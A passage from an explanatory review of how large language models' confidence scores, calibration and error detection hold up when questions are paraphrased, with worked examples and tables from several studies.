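- **Stable average calibration:** answers with a given score are right equally often under each wording. This requires a calibration curve or an ECE for each set.
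- **Stable scores for single questions:** each question keeps its score. This requires a comparison question by question.

In the example, ranking and average calibration are stable but individual scores are not. Ranking can also be stable when neither average calibration nor individual scores are. If each score under wording B were the square of the score under wording A, so that 0.9 became 0.81 and 0.7 became 0.49, the AUROC would stay at 0.66 but the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.15. Stable individual scores guarantee stable ranking and average calibration only if the correctness of each answer also stays the same.

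In practice, many answers change when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 79.2% of the original questions correctly in one test. When the questions were paraphrased, it missed 6.1% of those it had answered correctly and correctly answered 23.3% of those it had missed. The losses and gains each come to about 4.8% of all the questions, so overall accuracy stayed about the same even though nearly one answer in ten switched between right and wrong.

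The changes don't always cancel out. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, went from right to wrong on 14.0% of the questions and from wrong to right on 9.3%, so its accuracy fell by 4.7 points. If it had already been overconfident and its average confidence had stayed the same, its overconfidence would have grown by 4.7 points. With reasoning switched on, the figures were 7.0% and 4.4%.

### Ten sets of paraphrases

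The clearest evidence for stable ranking comes from *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, a 2024 study of eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The researchers used about 13,600 factual statements, half of them true, and 2,800 questions about people and things. A Mixtral model wrote ten paraphrases of each item, and an entailment model removed those that didn't both imply the original and follow from it, which left about eight per item. The researchers then made ten full sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every item.

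They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of true statements among those above a threshold, and recall is the share of all true statements that are above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for these statements, 0.5 for a random one.

Across the ten sets, the area varied by 5% to 10%. The least stable combination was a probe that predicted from the question alone whether Mistral 7B would answer correctly, and its standard deviation was only about 3 percentage points. The finding covers several kinds of score because the paper uses "P(True)" for any estimate of whether a statement is true, including sequence likelihood, verbalized confidence, the output of a trained probe, and the method usually called P(True).

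Stability means little for a score that ranks poorly, because a random ranking stays random under any paraphrase. On the questions, every method except the trained probe performed close to chance or below it on all but one of the models. The stability result is more useful for the probe, which ranked the statements well.

Single scores were much less stable. The probe gave many facts almost the same score under every paraphrase, but for many others the standard deviation was large. It reached 0.5, which is what results when half of the scores are near 0 and half near 1. The probe's overall ranking was therefore stable even though its scores for some facts varied widely, much as in the 100-question example. The study doesn't report calibration, and its measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, can't show whether calibration changed because it depends only on the order of the scores.

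The researchers also translated the statements into French and Polish, without retraining the probes they had trained on English. Translation changes a statement more than paraphrasing does, and it hurt ranking more. The probes' areas were 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish, compared with roughly 0.87 to 0.96 in English. The probes still performed well above chance for most models, but verbalized confidence and the usual P(True) method fell to chance on some Mistral models.

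Rank correlations between languages show how far individual facts kept their place in the order.

| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral 47B | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Falcon 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.65 | 0.53 |

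The larger models ranked the facts in much the same order across languages. But in every model, a statistical test found that the scores differed between languages by more than chance would explain. A threshold chosen in English could therefore work differently in French even if the order were nearly the same.

### One template compared with five

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, measured calibration using 7,731 facts and five equivalent sentence templates for each kind of fact. They gave the models statements rather than questions, filling each template with every candidate answer to produce sentences such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They took the most probable sentence as the model's choice and its share of the total probability as the confidence score.

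The table shows the calibration error for some of the 25 models in the main results, measured with a version of ECE that has 20 bins with equal numbers of answers. The margin is the gap between the two most probable candidates, so shares of 0.60 and 0.25 give a margin of 0.35. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are an older type of model, trained to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text.

| Model | One template | One template, margin | Five templates |
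|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| BERT large | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.198 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.274 |

Using five templates gave a lower error than the basic one-template score in all 25 models. It also gave a lower error than the margin in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Kissling and colleagues conclude that the models are highly sensitive to phrasing and that a score that ignores this sensitivity is largely unreliable.

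The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The five-template score adds up the confidence of the templates that chose the selected answer and divides by five. If three templates choose it with 0.90 confidence each, the score is 0.54. This calculation can only lower scores, and the one-template scores were too high, so some improvement was likely whatever caused the templates to disagree. The margin also lowers scores, and it removed much of the error without any rewording.

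The two scores may also apply to different answers. When the templates produced different answers, the researchers selected the one with the lowest one-template confidence. That answer is more likely to be wrong, so a low score is appropriate for it.

More importantly, the study doesn't report a separate error for each of the five templates. All five could have the same calibration curve, as in the 100-question example, or one could be far more overconfident than the rest. The pooled error doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the study doesn't establish whether average calibration is stable across templates.

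The paper does plot separate curves for one kind of edit, adding "possibly" or "certainly" to the sentence. In Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, "possibly" moved the curve closer to the diagonal. In the instruction-tuned versions, "certainly" also reduced overconfidence, the opposite of what the word suggests. But neither edit is a paraphrase, because adding such a word changes the claim. For example, "possibly died in Afghanistan" is a weaker claim than "died in Afghanistan".

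### A cutoff set on the original wording

The most direct test of whether calibration survives rewording comes from Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. It works in three steps:

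1. Take questions with known answers and record the probability that the model gives to each correct option.
2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.15 and a question's options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. The share of questions whose set includes the right answer is called coverage. It checks only one level of confidence, not the whole range as a calibration curve does. But it is close to how developers work in practice, since they choose a threshold on one collection of questions and apply it to others.

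The mathematical guarantee of 90% assumes that the new questions resemble those used to set the cutoff. To test the effect of rewording alone, the researchers set the cutoff on original questions and applied it to reworded ones. They used 3,000 questions for each step and gave every question six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The table shows coverage for Qwen3-8B's own probabilities.

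| Dataset | Original questions | Reworded, original cutoff | Reworded, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 89.8% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| HaluDial (dialogue replies) | 90.9% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 90.2% | 87.7% | 91.0% |
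| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 90.5% | 85.0% | 89.0% |

Coverage held up well on most of the general datasets. The small differences there could be chance, because a rate near 90% on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. On MedQA, the sets missed the right answer on 15% of the reworded questions, compared with 9.5% of the originals, and that 5.5-point difference is far too large to be chance. The result also depends on the model. On MMLU, coverage did not fall for Qwen3-8B, but it fell from 89.0% to 86.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90.0% to 87.2% for Phi-3-small.

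Some of the drop in coverage on MedQA may come from lost information rather than the new wording. The rewording procedure kept the first sentence that ended in a question mark, and if a rewrite failed the automatic checks, it requested another of at most 20 words, which is very short for MedQA's long patient descriptions. The researchers report similarity scores for the rewrites of three datasets, but not for MedQA. Setting a new cutoff on reworded MedQA questions brought coverage back to 89.0%, but the average set grew from 3.97 to 4.35 options. Sets would also grow if the rewrites had made the questions harder.

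Coverage can also look stable because the sets include too many options to be useful. Another scoring method in the study kept essentially all six options for every MedQA question, so its coverage was almost 100% under every wording. A saturated confidence score is similarly uninformative because it stays the same however the question is worded.

Even where coverage held, the sets for individual questions changed. On MMLU, the average set grew from 2.17 options to 2.55 after rewording, although coverage hardly changed. In a separate analysis of the five general datasets, coverage on reworded questions was 91.4% when the sets used the model's own probabilities, but an average of 0.36 options per question appeared in the set for one wording and not the other. About a third of the questions may have gained or lost one option, or fewer questions may have changed more.

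Xin and colleagues also looked at why coverage changes, using a score from a small trained classifier averaged over six paraphrases. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after rewording. This gap was widest on HaluDial, at 0.135, but coverage there fell by only 2.7 points. On MMLU the gap was 0.059, yet coverage fell by 4.5 points because more scores crossed the cutoff. The loss of coverage may thus depend more on where the scores shift than on how large the overall shift is.

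The size of these effects is uncertain. In this analysis, the classifier's coverage on reworded MMLU questions averaged 85.5% over three runs, but it was 92.1% in the main results, above the target. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A developer would need to repeat the test on their own questions rather than rely on either figure.

### Separate curves for each wording are rare

Few studies plot a calibration curve or report an ECE for each set of paraphrases, though the data to do this often exist. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested models on 1,664 questions about breast cancer patients, each in two wordings. One wording is "does the patient have metastatic disease?" and the other is "Is there evidence of metastatic breast cancer in the patient's record?"

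The researchers report accuracy for both wordings, which was 95.3% and 94.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The model's two answers agreed in meaning 97.3% of the time. The researchers calculated ECE only for the first wording, using a multiple-choice version of the task, so how it varies between wordings is unknown. ECE varied widely between models of similar accuracy, from 0.039 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.123 for Llama 3.1 70B.

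The accuracy figures suggest that the second wording could make weaker models more overconfident. With that wording, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on free-form answers fell from 72.6% to 68.2%. In the multiple-choice version, its average confidence was already 0.114 above its accuracy. If accuracy there also fell by 0.044 and confidence stayed the same, the gap would grow to about 0.158.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) used many more wordings, with 30 paraphrases per question. Its main analysis sorts the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty, but doesn't give a confidence score for each wording. The study also tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, some of which produce scores, but only on the original question. It can therefore show how wording affects correctness, but not whether confidence changes along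 with correctness.

Correctness did change often. When Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B got a factual question wrong, they answered it correctly under at least one of about ten variants 62% of the time. The variants included changes to the instruction and the sampling settings as well as to the wording. This test is generous because one correct answer is enough. Among the questions that a model could answer under some paraphrase, the typical success rate over all 30 paraphrases was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. High confidence would be wrong for these questions on the original wording and on most of the paraphrases.

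Other studies have measured related things, but not whether calibration holds from one wording to the next. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues calculated ECE and, separately, compared performance on original and paraphrased sentences. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) measured the calibration of a score that combines several rephrasings, not the calibration of each rephrasing. Robustness cannot be used as a substitute for calibration either, because Xia and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness and the Brier score.

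Dixon provides some of the most favourable evidence for stable single scores, since paraphrasing pushed few or none of the estimates outside the preset margin. But those estimates had been converted from the models' raw word probabilities. Before conversion, the uncertainty in those probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the true uncertainty, compared with 0.742 afterwards. The result supports stable single scores for a calibrated measurement in a narrow setting, but doesn't carry over to the raw probabilities that most software would use.

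Comparing curves also takes many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE above zero. If a bin holds n answers and each has an 80% chance of being right, the bin's accuracy will differ from its confidence by about 0.80 × √(0.16/n) on average, by chance alone. With ten equal bins like this, the ECE is about 0.10 for 100 questions, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Values of 0.03 and 0.05 for two wordings of 1,000 questions could easily come from the same underlying calibration. A researcher can test the difference by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping both wordings of each question together, and counting how often the gap between the two ECEs falls to zero or reverses.

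## Combining answers across paraphrases

A change in confidence between wordings makes any single score less reliable, but it can also be useful information. An answer that stays the same under every wording is probably safer to trust than one that changes, so a score that combines several wordings could be better than a score from one.

In the 100-question example, where both wordings are perfectly calibrated, averaging each question's two scores sorts the questions into three groups.

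| Average score | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 25 | 13 | 52% |

The Brier score improves from 0.150 to 0.145, and the AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.73. But the ECE worsens from 0 to 0.09 (0.25 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.18). Two low scores are stronger evidence of an error than one, but their average is no lower than the lower of the two. Replacing each average with its group's accuracy would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.134, but a developer needs questions with known answers to measure that accuracy.

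Pooling can also worsen the calibration of real models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the stated confidence in one reply with a score that combined five sampled replies. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, pooling roughly halved the average ECE, from 0.235 to 0.121. But GPT-5-mini was already well calibrated on CoQA, a set of conversational questions that it answered with about 95% accuracy, and pooling raised its ECE there from 0.010 to 0.108 and its Brier score from 0.041 to 0.086. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray replies pulled down scores that had been about right. The five replies were all to the same wording of a question, but stray replies to paraphrases would have the same effect.

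Averaging doesn't always make a model's output more stable. Xin and colleagues averaged Qwen3-8B's option probabilities over six wordings before building the sets of plausible answers. With the cutoff set on original questions, averaging lowered coverage on reworded ones from 91.4% to 86.1%. It also raised the number of options that differed between the sets for the original and reworded questions from 0.36 to 0.58 per question. Averaging worked better with their trained classifier, where it reduced this difference from 0.20 to 0.17 and left coverage just under 90%.

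### The share of the most common answer

*Just rephrase it!* tested a simple way to pool answers in 2024, on models that newer ones have long since replaced:

1. The model rewrites a multiple-choice question ten times, without changing the options.
2. It answers each version, always picking the most probable token.
3. The most common answer becomes the final answer, and its share of the ten replies becomes the confidence score.

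The researchers compared four ways of rewording a question, from swapping in synonyms to adding detail. They tested three models on three sets of school science questions. Their baseline was a single answer with an assumed confidence of 100%.

The table shows the results for expansion, which had the best Brier scores on average. The Brier score in the paper is the sum of the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2, and the baseline's score is twice its error rate.

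| Dataset | Model | Brier score, single answer | Brier score, ten expansions | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, ten expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral 7B | 0.517 | 0.509 | 74% | 60% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 2 7B | 1.034 | 0.778 | 48% | 37% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 2 13B | 0.983 | 0.715 | 51% | 44% |
| ARC-Easy | Mistral 7B | 0.269 | 0.310 | 87% | 74% |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 2 7B | 0.656 | 0.692 | 67% | 41% |
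| ARC-Easy | Llama 2 13B | 0.767 | 0.552 | 62% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA | Mistral 7B | 0.690 | 0.596 | 66% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 7B | 1.045 | 0.775 | 48% | 36% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 13B | 1.165 | 0.772 | 42% | 41% |

The Brier score improved in seven of the nine cases, but accuracy fell in all nine, by up to 27 percentage points. Some of the rewrites probably changed the question. One original question was which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the answer is saliva. The expanded version specified changes "through enzyme secretion", which points towards the two wrong options that mention enzymes.

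Assuming 100% confidence is also an easy baseline to beat. The probabilities of the option letters, used as the baseline instead, had a better Brier score than the best style of rephrasing in seven of the nine cases, but rephrasing had the higher AUROC in all nine. Part of the AUROC advantage may come from the damaged questions, since a rewrite that destroys the meaning tends to scatter the answers, which makes the resulting errors easy to spot.

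### Why rephrasing softens confidence

The paper explains the improvement with a simple model of a choice between two answers. Suppose the log odds of answer A over its rival are m. Each rephrasing shifts them by a random amount, and the model picks A whenever the result is above zero. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with scale s, the share of rephrasings that lead to A is:

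share = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/s))

At s = 1, the share equals the probability the model gives to A. A larger s moves the share towards 0.5, which helps if the model was overconfident. For a probability of 0.90, m is 2.20, and setting s = 2 lowers the share to 0.75.

When the model also picks tokens at random, sampling adds its own shifts. The paper combines the two sources in an approximation, where p is the model's probability for A:

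share ≈ 0.5 + (p − 0.5) / √(s_sampling² + s_rephrasing²)

The softening depends on how much the rephrasings vary. If they barely change the log odds, so that s is 0.5, the share in the example rises to 0.99 and the score becomes more overconfident than before. The researchers adjusted how varied the rephrasings were to balance accuracy and calibration, which in effect tunes s.

If softening were the only benefit, paraphrasing would take more work than necessary. An earlier version of *Just rephrase it!* acknowledges that adjusting the scores from plain repeated sampling should match the best results from rephrasing. In six of the nine cases tested with random sampling, even the best style of rephrasing had a worse Brier score than repeating the original question.

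### More wordings or more samples

Softening every confidence score by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged. So if scores from several wordings rank right answers above wrong ones better than scores from repeated samples of one wording, the extra wordings must add information. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested this by spreading a fixed number of replies over more paraphrases. It used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and scored uncertainty by how much the replies differed in meaning.

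The paper calls its results "calibration", but the measure is AUROC, so they show discrimination. Each score in the table uses twelve replies.

| Model and dataset | 1 wording, 12 replies | 2 wordings, 6 replies each | 4 wordings, 3 replies each | 6 wordings, 2 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
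| Llama 2 7B chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

Using paraphrases helped GPT-3.5 and the chat model but made almost no difference for the base model. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one reply to each of six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, better than twelve replies to one wording. This comparison excludes the calls needed to write the paraphrases.

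Unlike *Just rephrase it!*, the study found no loss of accuracy from paraphrasing. However, its baseline repeatedly sampled answers to one randomly chosen paraphrase instead of the original question, so any loss from paraphrasing would have affected the method and the baseline equally.

### Splitting uncertainty by source

*Mapping from Meaning* also separates the uncertainty due to wording from the rest. It turns each reply into a list of numbers, chosen so that replies with similar meanings have similar numbers, and adds up the variance of each number. If Y is a reply and θ is the wording that produced it, the law of total variance gives:

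Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term on the right is the average variance among replies to the same wording. The second term is the variance of the average reply across wordings, which is the part due to wording.

Suppose a model answers "Showtime" all four times to one wording of a question, but "Showtime" twice and "HBO" twice to another. With Showtime coded as 1 and HBO as 0, the variances within the two wordings are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The mean answers to the two wordings are 1 and 0.5, and the variance between those means is 0.0625. The total variance is therefore 0.1875, and a third of it comes from the difference in wording.

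Chance could account for much of that third, because batches of replies differ by chance even when wording has no effect. The paper gives the share expected from chance as 1/n, where n is the number of replies per wording. In the example, n is 4, so the expected share is a quarter.

With two wordings and six replies each, wording would account for 16.7% of the variance by chance. It accounted for 34.0% of the base Llama model's variance on TriviaQA and 25.5% on Natural Questions. For the chat model, the shares were 38.0% and 32.1%. The researchers conclude that training the model for chat made it more sensitive to wording.

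Part of that gap may come from how the share is calculated. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper adds a small constant to the variance due to wording and twice that constant to the total, so a question with identical replies gets a share of 50%. If the chat model gave identical replies more often, its average would move towards 50% even if it were no more sensitive to wording. Consistent with this, the gap on TriviaQA shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.7 as the chance level rises to 50%, although a real difference could also be harder to see at that level. The AUROC results don't have this problem, and they also suggest wording mattered more for the chat model.

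The share due to wording can be much larger in other tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use images to score a robot's progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated an instruction and 0.52 when they paraphrased it. These are reward scores, not confidence scores, but they show that repeatedly sampling one wording can miss most of the variation.

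### Disagreement as a sign of difficulty

Disagreement between paraphrases may also show how hard a question is for other models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. It defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models, from a group of eight, that got it wrong.

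Each model answered seven versions of a problem, which gives 21 pairs of answers. The agreement score is the share of pairs in which both answers are the same, and disagreement is 1 minus this score. In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly chose E for the original wording of a problem that involved solving an equation with complex numbers.

| Version | Extracted answer |
|---|---|
| Rephrased question | E |
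| Reordered information | A |
| Equivalent notation | E |
| Structured outline | A |
| Dialogue | None |
| Options in a table | A |
| Chinese translation | None |

The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so 4 of the 21 pairs match. Agreement is therefore 0.19, and disagreement is 0.81. Six of the eight models got this problem wrong. Taking the most common answer, as *Just rephrase it!* does, would have changed Qwen's correct E to A.

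The two missing answers count as disagreeing with everything, including each other. Without them, four of the ten remaining pairs match and disagreement falls to 0.60. Counting missing answers as disagreements prevents them from looking consistent, but the score then reflects formatting failures and unfinished replies as well as uncertainty. If harder problems cause more such failures, the rule could strengthen the link between disagreement and difficulty for reasons unrelated to wording.

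The table shows the average rank correlation between difficulty and four signals.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven versions | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Spread of meanings in seven replies to the original | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average entropy of the token probabilities | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Disagreement was a much better guide to difficulty than token entropy. The first two rows average four models and the last two average eight, but this doesn't explain the gap, because token entropy did slightly worse, at 0.232 and 0.196, on the four models with data for every signal.

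The advantage over repeated sampling was small, at 0.05 and 0.02. Solution length did about as well and needs only a single reply. Each new version of the question needs one call to write it and another to answer it, plus a check that the meaning hasn't changed. Some versions, such as the dialogue and the translation, also go well beyond paraphrase.

Disagreement correlated with difficulty even among problems the model answered correctly (0.550 on E2H-AMC and 0.423 on HARP), so it measures more than whether the model was right. That also means it isn't a confidence score, because a strong model can be right to be confident about a problem that most other models fail.

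Bao and colleagues also used agreement to decide which questions to pass to GPT-5.5, a stronger model. They picked questions with intermediate agreement, because the stronger model often fails on the hardest questions too. Accuracy was 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, or about 1 to 12 more correct answers on the 280 test questions. In these tests they reworded only the instructions around each question, so the gains don't show whether paraphrasing the question itself would help.

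### Errors that survive every wording

Pooling answers across paraphrases can reveal when a model is guessing, but it gives high confidence to misconceptions the model has learned. If a model gives the same wrong answer to all ten paraphrases, its pooled confidence is 1.00. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests that errors which vary with the prompt tend to come from guessing, while persistent errors tend to come from misconceptions or false information in the training data.

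Kim and colleagues draw a similar distinction between errors that an equivalent phrasing can correct and errors that recur under every phrasing. For 62% of factual errors, they found at least one variant that produced a correct answer, which suggests that rephrasing can correct many errors. But if only one reply in ten is correct, a wrong answer can still have a pooled confidence of up to 0.9.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well agreement-based scores detect errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 replies to each question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. A score based on how much the replies differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors were about as common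 or slightly more common.

These tests repeated a single wording, so the models might have given different answers to paraphrases of some questions they repeatedly got wrong. For errors that persist across paraphrases, a different model may be more useful than another paraphrase. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B consistently repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one on the first model improved detection of repeated errors in every model they tested.
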